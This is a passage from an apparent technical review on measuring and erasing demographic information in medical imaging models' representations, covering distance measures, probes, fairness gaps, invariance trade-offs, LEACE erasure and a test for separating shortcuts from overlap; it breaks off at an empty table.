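Averaging over all the numbers in the representation then gives a score from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. Once the groups no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the score.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For two groups of equal size, the auditor sorts the values in each group, pairs them in order and averages the absolute differences. Alloula and colleagues again do this for each number in the representation and average the results. The distance keeps growing as the groups move apart, but it also doubles if all of a layer's values double, so comparisons between layers or models require rescaling.

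The Fréchet distance uses each group's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together:

Fréchet distance = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A^½ Σ_B Σ_A^½)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Unlike the averages over single numbers, it accounts for correlations, but it ignores every feature of a distribution's shape beyond its mean and covariance. The covariance matrix of a 1,024-number vector also has 524,800 distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a small group.

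The measures can disagree even when each input is represented by a single number. In these examples, group A follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Group B | Difference of means | Total variation | Wasserstein | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same curve, moved by 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Same curve, moved by 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| Same mean, twice the spread | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1 |
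| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |

Averaging total variation over single numbers can hide a large separation. If one number out of 1,024 separates the groups perfectly and the rest have the same distribution in both groups, the average is about 0.001. In the earlier example where two numbers are always equal in group A and always different in group B, the average is zero. A probe gives a lower bound on the total variation of the whole vector, because its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate can't exceed that total variation. For White patients in CheXpert, the sex probe on Glocker and colleagues' disease detector had rates of 0.90 and 0.14, so total variation between men and women was at least about 0.76.

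### Small groups and true labels

Small groups make total variation look larger than it is. Suppose two groups have identical distributions, spread evenly over 50 bins. With 60 people in each group, a bin contains 1.2 people from each on average, so a bin will often have three people from one group and none from the other. The formula takes absolute values, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the measured total variation averages about 0.48. With 600 people per group it averages 0.16, and with 6,000 it averages 0.05. Alloula and colleagues ran into this problem with HAM10000, a collection of skin images. Their test set had 1,000 images, and even randomly chosen groups had a total variation above 0.25.

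The remedy is to shuffle the group labels, recompute the distance with the same group sizes, and compare the real value with the shuffled ones. The other distances need this check too, because they can't fall below zero and chance differences push them upward.

The distance between groups also depends on how common disease is in each group. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans show pleural effusion. A representation that recorded only whether the patient had an effusion would separate the groups by a total variation distance of 0.11. Computing the distance separately for scans with and without effusion would give zero in both cases.

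Total variation between groups with the same true label also limits how much their error rates can differ. The vectors that a classifier flags as diseased form a region of the representation space, and the share of a group's ill patients in that region is the group's true-positive rate. If total variation between two groups' ill patients is 0.05, their true-positive rates can therefore differ by at most 0.05. The same holds for healthy patients and false-positive rates. This limit applies to total variation computed on the whole vector, and averaging total variation over the vector's individual numbers can give a much smaller value.

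The overall distance is still worth reporting. It includes differences in prevalence, which affect how many people in each group the model flags, and it doesn't depend on the diagnoses being correct. It also uses all the data, whereas only 175 of the 1,000 HAM10000 test images were malignant.

### What PCA and t-SNE plots can show

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which representations vary most, and auditors plot the first few. In Glocker and colleagues' ordinary disease detector, the first component separated scans by disease, and the plots showed no visible pattern by sex or race. SPLIT still predicted sex with AUROCs above 0.9. Group information can lie in directions with little variation, or be spread thinly over many, so a model can contain it even when the plots don't show it.

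In the multitask network, sex dominated the first component and disease the second, while race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. PCA always produces components at right angles, so the angle is not evidence that the tasks are largely unrelated, though Glocker and colleagues suggest it may indicate this. The groups' distributions along the disease component did not differ significantly, which is better evidence.

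They compared those distributions with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The tests detected differences that were hard to see. In the ordinary detector, Black patients differed from both White and Asian patients along the second component (p < 0.0001) and in their scores for pleural effusion, the condition that still had a performance gap. But in a large dataset, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

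Checking many components also produces false alarms. An auditor who tested 20 components in each of 32 layers would run 640 tests and expect 32 to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a language model with random weights. Several of the model's components appeared to correlate with whether a film review was positive before correction for the number of tests. Glocker and colleagues did make this correction.

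The other common plot, t-SNE, places points on a page so that close neighbours in the representation stay close. It can reveal clusters worth investigating, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them don't reliably reflect the original distances. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) therefore shows average distances in the original space beside its t-SNE plots. In those plots, groups overlapped more for a detector trained to separate disease information from demographic information than for an ordinary detector. The similarity between the detector's representations and those of a network trained on demographics also fell by 59%. Yet nonlinear probes could still predict sex from its representations with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the ordinary detector.

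## Whether more group information means more unfairness

A high probe score is a useful warning only if models that encode more group information also tend to treat groups less equally. The largest experiment on this question found that they do, but other experiments and some short proofs show that the relationship can disappear or even reverse, particularly when a disease is more common in one group than in another.

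### Evidence from 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR. Each network learned one of four labels: "no finding", pleural effusion, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The networks covered every combination of these labels with four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings of options such as the learning rate, and three random seeds. The methods included ordinary training and two, DANN and CDANN, that train the network against a second network that learns to predict the patient's group from the representation.

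Yang and colleagues measured how much group information each network encoded by freezing the network and fitting a linear probe to its penultimate layer. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the network classified ill patients as healthy in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. After excluding networks with an AUROC for disease below 0.7, they correlated the probe's AUROC with the gap.

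| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, which is 67% in the first row and 35% in the last. The reported p-values imply that each correlation covers only about 25 to 35 networks. The rows cover five of the 16 possible pairs of label and attribute.

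These correlations compare versions of one detector trained on the same data with different settings. They suggest that an auditor choosing between such versions should expect a smaller gap from the one with the lower probe score. They don't show that the group information causes the gap, because changing the learning rate alters everything a network learns. A setting that makes the network fit its training images more closely might strengthen both traces of age and signs of disease that are clearer in older patients. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it.

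The correlations also don't measure the size of the gap that all versions share. If the gaps ranged from 15 to 20 points and the correlation were perfect, the version with the least group information would still have a gap of 15 points.

They also don't show that the most decodable attribute has the largest gap. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on the model CheXzero identified women with an AUROC of 0.92 and patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUROC of 0.94. On a Spanish collection of X-rays, the miss rates of the youngest adults and the oldest patients differed by more than 20 points for 45 of 48 findings, while those of women and men differed by more than five points for only 31. The probe scores are too similar to explain this difference. A likelier reason is that 20-year-olds and 85-year-olds differ more in their diseases and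 anatomy than women and men do.

### Fairness at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that detected disease well in the Boston data also did so elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. For pleural effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 such pairs and between 0 and 0.5 for three more.

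A fair model can become unfair on a new dataset because the change affects one group more than another. One network trained on CheXpert had no significant gap between the sexes on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men.

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. The researchers compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the original data. Each rule chose among the networks that detected disease nearly as well as the best one. They judged each rule by how much the chosen network's gap on new data exceeded that of the fairest network available. Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, choosing the network with the least decodable group information worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest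 gap on the original data. Of the six training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap on new data.

It is hard to say how reliable this advantage is. The paper gives it a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, but the test compares sets of 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and drawing more resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also share many images and networks. Still, the result is plausible. If a network uses a connection between age and disease that holds in Boston but not in Hanoi, its errors will probably become more uneven across age groups when it is moved to Hanoi.

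### What matching representations guarantee

Parikh and colleagues argue against aiming for representations that contain no group information. They distinguish two versions of this goal. Marginal invariance requires the representations of the two groups to have the same overall distribution. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same true label, so the representations of ill patients must have the same distribution in both groups, and so must those of healthy patients.

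Marginal invariance implies demographic parity. Whether a model flags someone depends only on their representation, so if representations have the same distribution in both groups, the model flags the same share of each.

Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, by the same argument applied first to ill patients and then to healthy ones.

Neither statement is true in reverse. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that groups can have equal error rates at a cut-off even when their representations, and the risk scores based on them, have different distributions.

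The trouble with marginal invariance begins when prevalence differs. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, and a perfect classifier reduces each patient to one number, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. A probe that tries to identify members of group A can use only this number. Its AUROC is the chance that a random member of A has a higher number than a random member of B, plus half the chance of a tie:

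AUROC = 0.4 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60

The representation contains only correct diagnoses, yet the probe predicts group better than chance. If the auditor runs the probe on just the ill patients, they all have the same representation, so the AUROC is 0.5.

For a single yes-or-no label, a probe that predicts the group from a perfect diagnosis has an AUROC of one half plus half the difference in prevalence between the groups. More labels provide more information about the group. With ten independent diseases, each affecting 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.84 by counting each patient's diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation that predicts the group from the true labels alone.

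Now suppose a developer requires demographic parity. The earlier bound then applies, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 0.2 here. In each group, the share flagged minus the share ill equals the false alarms minus the misses. The error rate is the sum of false alarms and misses, so it can't be smaller than the gap between the share flagged and the share ill. If the model flags 30% of each group, its error rate is therefore at least 10% in both. If it flags 20%, its error rate is at least 20% in group A and can be zero in group B.

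Under demographic parity, the errors also fall unevenly between the groups. If a model flags 30 of 100 patients in each group with as few mistakes as possible, it catches 30 of the 40 ill patients in group A and raises no false alarms. In group B, it catches all 20 ill patients but wrongly flags 10 of the 80 healthy ones. The model therefore misses a quarter of the ill patients in group A and none in group B, while the perfect classifier missed nobody.

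Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem, since the perfect classifier already satisfies it, but it has drawbacks. Petersen and colleagues consider a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. If the ill patients' representations must match, a severe case in that group gets the same representation, and so the same risk score, as a milder case in the other. Matching scores within each label also generally conflicts with calibration by group. Yang's team found a related trade-off among their "no finding" networks, where those with smaller age gaps in error rates had larger age gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85).

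The two kinds of invariance also differ when a model moves to a new population. A group's overall distribution combines the distributions of its ill and healthy patients, weighted by prevalence. If prevalence changes in only one group, the groups' overall distributions stop matching, but the distributions within each label stay the same. When Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in prevalence in an experiment, the demographic parity gap of a marginally matched model rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalized-odds gap of a model matched within labels fell from 0.05 to 0.03.

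### Forcing representations to match

Parikh and colleagues measured the size of these effects in practice using fair normalizing flows, a method that adjusts representations until the two groups' distributions nearly match. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the task in a Dutch census dataset is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation. The researchers increased the difference in prevalence by removing half of the women with positive labels. After this, 6% of women and 31% of men had positive labels in Adult, compared with 20% of women and 62% of men in the Dutch data.

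The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Dataset and training | Task AUROC | Probe AUROC for sex | Probe AUROC within a label | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, matched overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, matched within labels | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
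| Dutch, matched overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, matched within labels | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

On the Dutch data, matching the overall distributions of women and men removed nearly all information about sex and nearly all of the demographic parity gap. But the equalized-odds gap grew sixfold, the task AUROC fell by 0.19, and sex became slightly easier to decode among people with the same label. The proportion of people in high-level occupations differs between women and men, so the overall distributions can match only if women and men with the same label are treated differently.

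The Dutch result is firmer than the Adult result. The figures above use the cut-off that best separates positive from negative cases. At a cut-off of 0.5, overall matching still increases the equalized-odds gap on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22. But on Adult it reduces the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the matched model then predicts a high income for very few people of either sex. Overall matching also reduced the gap in one of the three other tabular datasets, the one on reoffending.

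The benefit of matching within labels is less certain, because an appendix that lists each training run conflicts with the main results. It gives equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult and 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data, all larger than with ordinary training. The conflict doesn't weaken the case against overall matching, where the appendix and the main results agree.

The pattern was different for chest X-rays. Parikh and colleagues removed half of the CheXpert images of women with the condition, then matched the sexes overall at several strengths.

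| Condition and training | Probe AUROC for sex | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs, moderate matching | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Fluid in the lungs, strongest matching | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart, moderate matching | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, strongest matching | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Moderate matching removed much of the information about sex and most of the gap, while lowering the AUROC for disease by less than 0.01. The strongest setting brought part of the gap back but hardly changed the probe's score, so an auditor who looked only at that score would have missed the increase in the gap.

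### The least group information without the smallest gap

Deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture of a face is real or AI-generated, are a clear exception to the pattern in Yang's networks. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on 329,309 test images of people in six groups, defined by gender and three ranges of skin tone. On a smaller sample, they also trained linear probes to identify the group from four detectors' representations. Always guessing the most common group would be right 17.0% of the time.

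| Detector | Probe accuracy for group | Largest gap in error rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 55.1% | 17.6 |
| DAG-FDD | 37.7% | 12.2 |
| PG-FDD | 22.1% | 9.6 |
| IIL | 41.1% | 1.5 |

The first three detectors fit the expected pattern, with smaller gaps where the group is harder to decode. IIL, the researchers' own method, is an exception because its representations contain far more group information than PG-FDD's, but its gap is less than a sixth as large. During training, IIL penalises differences in false-positive rates between groups and favours a decision rule that works equally well for all of them. Both act on the detector's outputs, so group information can remain in the representation as long as the output doesn't depend on it in a way that creates unequal errors.

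The researchers chose the final version of IIL by its gaps on the test images, so the figure of 1.5 is somewhat optimistic. The version from the next round of training scored nearly as well, so this choice can't explain the difference from PG-FDD. The linear probe might also have missed group information that PG-FDD encodes in a more complicated form.

One of their tests shows why a gap in false-positive rates between groups should never be judged alone. When they kept the penalty on false-positive differences but left out the part that favours a shared decision rule, the detector called every image fake, so all six groups had the same false-positive rate of 100%.

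More group information is more likely to mean more unfairness in recommendation systems, because the usual aim is to give groups similar recommendations, a form of demographic parity. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, trained film recommenders on data from about 6,000 users. Several of the recommenders were designed to hide users' gender and age. The researchers measured how well a classifier could predict these attributes from a user's representation and from the 40 films recommended to that user.

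Training a recommender to hide the attributes made recommendations more alike across groups. The attributes became almost impossible to predict from the recommendations while they could still be predicted from the representations with an AUROC of about 0.6. Removing the remaining information would therefore have done little for parity and would probably have made the recommendations worse. However, predicting a user's gender from 40 films is difficult, so the classifiers may have failed to detect some small differences.

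Recommenders whose representations revealed the same amount of group information also produced lists that revealed different amounts. At a given representation score, one of two methods for hiding this information gave more similar lists on the real film data, while the other did so on artificial data in which the groups' tastes were more alike.

Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the representation score is at best an upper limit on how much group membership can influence the output. That limit holds only if the output depends on the representation alone, but these systems also exclude films a user has already seen, which brings in group information separately. In their artificial data, a system that offered everyone the most popular items still gave the groups different lists, because the groups had already seen different items.

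### When removing group information improves accuracy

Besides a smaller gap, another possible goal is accurate predictions for every group. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask whether removing group information helps a model achieve this. They divide the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset of such photographs unbiased if skin colour doesn't help predict the label once the lesion's features are known.

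They then prove that removal can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Removal is effective only if an ordinary model would have encoded skin colour. Assuming that an ordinary model keeps only what helps it predict the label, skin colour must have been helpful in the training data, so those data are biased.
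2. Removal is harmless only if it discards nothing that would help on the test data. Skin colour must therefore add nothing there, so the test data are unbiased.
3. The same distribution can't be both biased and unbiased.

The first step makes a strong assumption. Glocker and colleagues could predict race from a network with random weights, so real networks also carry group information that training did not select. The proof also assumes unlimited training data. With limited data, hiding a distracting feature could in principle improve what a model learns, so the practical question needs experiments.

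Jones and colleagues carried out 660 training runs on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, covering 11 dataset-attribute pairs. When the training and test data came from the same source, a method similar in principle to DANN reduced accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every pair.

They next introduced a bias into one group's training data and tested the models on unaltered data. They corrupted that group's images in some runs, dropped some of its cases in others, and gave it wrong labels in the rest. Removing group information improved accuracy for the affected group only when the images were corrupted and the group was easy to decode. It did little for the other two biases. Where the group was hard to decode, removal substantially lowered accuracy in both groups, perhaps because the few features that revealed the group were also signs of disease.

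In these experiments, a high probe score thus also identified the datasets in which removal did the least damage. Across the 11 pairs, the rank correlation between decodability and the benefit of removal was 0.60 for the unaffected group and 0.56 for the affected group. The planted biases are simpler than real ones, and the researchers had to treat the original datasets as unbiased, which they may not be.

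### How both sets of results can be right

Yang's team and the critics often measured different things. A gap in error rates can shrink while accuracy falls in both groups, so a method that succeeds by Yang's measure can fail by Jones's. The choice of measure also matters for the FRAME audit. Adding racial information to representations did not significantly change the AUROC gap in that audit, but it could still have changed miss rates at a shared cut-off.

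The experiments also began with different amounts of unnecessary group information, which the formula for a perfect diagnosis can roughly measure. If a representation reveals nothing about the group beyond the true label, a probe's AUROC can't exceed one half plus half the difference in prevalence between the groups. Any excess over that limit reflects unnecessary group information.

| Data used by Parikh and colleagues | Prevalence in the two sexes | Most that the label can explain | Probe AUROC, ordinary training |
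|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, fluid in the lungs | 21% and 31% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Dutch census | 20% and 62% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The chest X-ray detector encodes far more information about sex than it needs to detect disease, so a method can remove much of that information before removing information about disease. On the Dutch data, this surplus is small. Reducing the probe's score to 0.52 removed much of the information the model needed to predict occupation, and the resulting errors affected women and men unequally.

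This would also explain the correlations among Yang's networks. They all learned from the same patients, so differences in prevalence were the same for every version of a detector, and the versions differed mostly in their surplus. If networks use part of that surplus as a shortcut, those with more of it will tend to have larger gaps. An auditor can check for a surplus by running the probe separately on ill and healthy patients, which removes the effect of differences in prevalence. However, finding a surplus doesn't show that the model uses it.

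DANN gave the fairest networks at new hospitals in Yang's experiments, which the team attributes to the removal of demographic information. But when Parikh and colleagues applied DANN to CheXpert, probes could still predict sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Yet the equalized-odds gaps were only 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 for the ordinary detectors in their main experiment. Parikh's team suggests that such methods may help by restraining what a network learns in general, rather than by removing group information. In that case, the slightly lower probe score would be a side effect of the training rather than the cause of the smaller gap.

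## How to test whether a model uses group information

A probe can show that a representation contains group information, but to find out whether predictions depend on it, an auditor has to change the representation. The usual method, erasure, is to remove the directions that reveal the group and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information about parts of speech from a language model's representations, passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words, and recorded how the predictions changed.

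### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model reduces each patient to two numbers. The first is 1 if a sign of disease is visible in the image and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the patient is over 60 and 0 otherwise. Half the ill patients have the visible sign, no healthy patient has it, and illness is three times as common in the older group.

| | Ill, sign visible | Ill, no visible sign | Healthy |
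|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Under 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Erasing age takes four steps:

1. Find the group direction. The average vector is (0.3, 1) for older patients and (0.1, 0) for younger ones, so the direction *d* from one to the other is (0.2, 1).
2. Project it out. The auditor subtracts from each patient's vector *v* the part that lies along *d*:

   new vector = *v* − [(*v* · *d*) / (*d* · *d*)] × *d*

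All the patients now lie on a single line. Apart from a scaling factor, a patient's position on it is the first number minus 0.2 times the second, and the average position is 0.1 in both age groups.
3. Retrain the disease classifier on the new vectors.
4. Measure the drop in AUROC. The original classifier ranks patients with the visible sign highest, then older patients without it, then younger patients without it, which gives an AUROC of 0.854. The retrained classifier has an AUROC of 0.646, so the erasure cost is 0.208.

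The original classifier did use age, but less than the drop in AUROC suggests. A classifier that used only the visible sign would have an AUROC of 0.75, so losing the age number accounts for half of the drop. The other half occurs because the visible sign is more common in older patients, so the group direction also contains a little of that sign. Projecting out the group direction gives every older patient a score 0.2 lower than a younger patient with the same findings.

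### What LEACE guarantees

Many recent audits use least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can predict the group no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. To see the "if" direction, suppose the groups' average vectors are equal. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so every linear score also has the same average in each group. The usual training losses are convex, so variation around that average cannot lower the loss, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

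The LEACE formula is:

new vector = *v* − W⁺PW(*v* − average vector)

W rescales the representation so that its numbers have equal variance and no correlation. P picks out the directions in the rescaled space that correlate with the group, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The simple projection in the example also equalises the group averages, but LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors.

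LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both limits on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used for fitting and 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photographs.

Equal averages don't rule out a difference in ranking either. In the two-number example, the erased position still separates older from younger patients with an AUROC of 0.73 if low values count as "older". A probe score of 0.5 on the fitting data therefore shows only that the software worked. To find out how much group information remains, an auditor needs a nonlinear probe and data from new patients.

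### The cost of removing anything at all

Almost any edit to a representation makes predictions somewhat worse, so a decline after erasure means little without a comparison. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats the process until probes fail. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

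*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows how misleading the older method, INLP, can be. BERT's score for predicting hidden words fell from 57.0 to 17.0 when INLP removed one linguistic property, but it fell even further, to 9.2, when random directions were removed in the same way. The first drop is therefore not good evidence that BERT relied on the property. With LEACE, the score was 48.2 after removing the property and 56.5 after removing random directions, so BERT probably did use the property, though much less than the INLP result suggests.

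### When group and disease go together

The penalty on older patients in the two-number example is one case of the conflict between marginal and class-conditional invariance described earlier. He et al. prove that the conflict also applies to averages. When a label and a group are associated, an erasure that equalises the groups' overall averages can't also equalise their averages among people with the same label, unless it removes all linear information about the label.

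To calculate the penalty, suppose ill patients score *s* higher on average than healthy ones, and prevalence differs between two groups by *b*. If patients with the same diagnosis had the same average score in both groups, the groups' overall averages would differ by *b* × *s*. Erasure removes that difference by lowering the scores of the group with more disease by *b* × *s*, which is the penalty. In the example, prevalence differs by 0.4 and the visible sign is 0.5 higher on average in ill patients, so the penalty is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

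He's team found the same effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing information about tubes with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because it could still use information that the linear classifier could not.

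The linear drop of 0.176 overstates the classifier's reliance on tubes. When He's team compared X-rays with the same diagnosis and erased only the differences between those with and without a tube, the drop was 0.042. In the two-number example, the same change would remove only the age number and halve the drop to 0.104. Neither version removed all the tube information, since a probe could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of about 0.77.

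### Separating shortcuts from overlap

As the earlier glaucoma example showed, even a correctly measured drop in performance may reflect either a shortcut or an overlap between signs of disease and signs of ageing. Sharma designed a test to distinguish the two. A shortcut works only when age or sex predicts the diagnosis, but an overlap is present in the images regardless. If an auditor selects patients so that age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, a drop caused by a shortcut should disappear, while one caused by an overlap should remain.

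The test has six steps:

1. Take the diseased patients in random order and pair each one with an unused healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by no more than two years.
2. Train a disease classifier on the pairs and record its AUROC on patients held out from training.
3. Erase two directions, one between the averages for men and women and one between the averages for patients above and below 60. Then retrain the classifier and record the loss.
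4. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient at random, rebuild the two directions from these false labels, and record the loss again. Repeat this 20 times.
5. Subtract the average loss with false labels from the loss with real ones:

   excess cost = loss after erasing real age and sex − average loss after erasing shuffled age and sex

6. Repeat everything with 20 different random pairings.

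Pairing removes the shortcut in the two-number example. It leaves 40 older and 20 younger pairs, in which age does not predict illness and the visible sign is equally common in both age groups. The classifier's AUROC is then 0.75 both before and after erasure. If the disease itself raised the second number, erasure would still lower the AUROC.

The shuffled labels matter because some layers lose accuracy whatever the auditor removes. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing real age and sex lowered accuracy among age-matched patients by 0.023, but erasing shuffled labels lowered it by 0.024. Repeating the pairings guards against a result that depends on one random draw. Sharma considers an overlap only if erasing the real labels lowers accuracy more than erasing shuffled ones in at least 18 of the 20 pairings. That count measures stability rather than statistical significance,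 since the pairings reuse the same patients.

Sharma applied the test to three retinal-photograph models and three chest X-ray models, with two diseases or datasets for each. Erasure lowered AUROC in all 12 combinations. Each row of the table gives the range across three models. A negative excess means erasing the real labels lowered AUROC less than erasing shuffled ones.

| Disease (dataset) | Cost in all patients | Excess cost, matched on age | Excess cost, matched on age and sex |
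|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (PAPILA) | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | Not tested |
| Glaucoma (ODIR-5K) | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Enlarged heart (NIH ChestX-ray14) | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Fluid around the lungs (NIH ChestX-ray14) | 0.013 to 0.022 | Within 0.001 of zero | Within 0.001 of zero |

Performance fell most in PAPILA, a collection of 420 eyes in which the healthy people are younger than the patients. After Sharma matched 79 pairs on age, the drop was no longer detectable. The classifiers still detected glaucoma in the matched eyes with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so the matching had not made the task impossible.

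For enlarged hearts, and for one model of glaucoma in ODIR-5K, a small excess remained after age matching in nearly every pairing. An auditor who matched only on age would have called it an overlap with ageing. Matching on sex as well removed the excess with almost no loss of pairs, which points to a shortcut based on sex. Auditors should therefore match on every attribute they erase.

### Trials with known answers

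A test that never finds an overlap is informative only if it can detect one when it exists. Sharma therefore altered real data so that the right answer was known.

In one trial, Sharma strengthened the association between age and glaucoma in ODIR-5K by choosing younger healthy patients, which widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For the retinal model RETFound, the performance loss in all patients nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after age matching barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, because matching had removed the added confounding.

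Another trial created an artificial overlap by shifting the representations of diseased patients along the age direction, regardless of their actual age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess of 0.007 for RETFound and 0.024 for a chest X-ray model. The excess was positive in all ten pairings for both models.

Sharma also invented disease labels that depended on age only as a shortcut, so the test should have found no overlap. It found none in six attempts with RETFound, but with DINOv2 it found a false overlap in three of six, with an excess of up to 0.005. Sharma takes 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve. By that standard, none of the 12 combinations shows an overlap once the known attributes are matched.

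The trials also show that the test could miss a real overlap, because an overlap can cause a large drop in performance in the full data and leave almost no trace after matching. The planted overlap that gave an excess of 0.007 had increased the drop across all patients from 0.022 to 0.125. Sharma attributes the small excess to the retrained classifier, which rebuilds much of the lost signal from correlated directions. In another version of the trial, which defined the disease by a patient's position along the age direction, the test detected nothing.

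The shortcut explanation is best supported for enlarged hearts, where planted overlaps gave a far larger excess than the real data did. It is weaker for PAPILA because, with only 79 pairs, the excess for DINOv2 ranged from −0.023 to 0.007 across pairings. A limit of 0.005 derived from larger datasets therefore can't apply there.

Other evidence from PAPILA does suggest that the model uses a shortcut. The ten healthy eyes with the highest glaucoma scores came from people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest scores. An ophthalmologist who did not know the scores estimated similar cup-to-disc ratios, a main sign of glaucoma, in both sets (0.35 and 0.37). However, the high-scoring images were also of poorer quality, which may have affected the scores.

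### Whether erasure narrows the gap

To learn whether group information also contributes to unequal errors, an auditor has to measure the group gap before and after erasure.

Askari and Golnari tested small neural networks trained on frozen representations of CheXpert images. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together, then compared underdiagnosis rates, the share of ill patients a network labeled "no finding". The reference groups were patients aged 60 to 80 for age and White patients for race.

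| Group | BiomedCLIP gap, before and after | RAD-DINO gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
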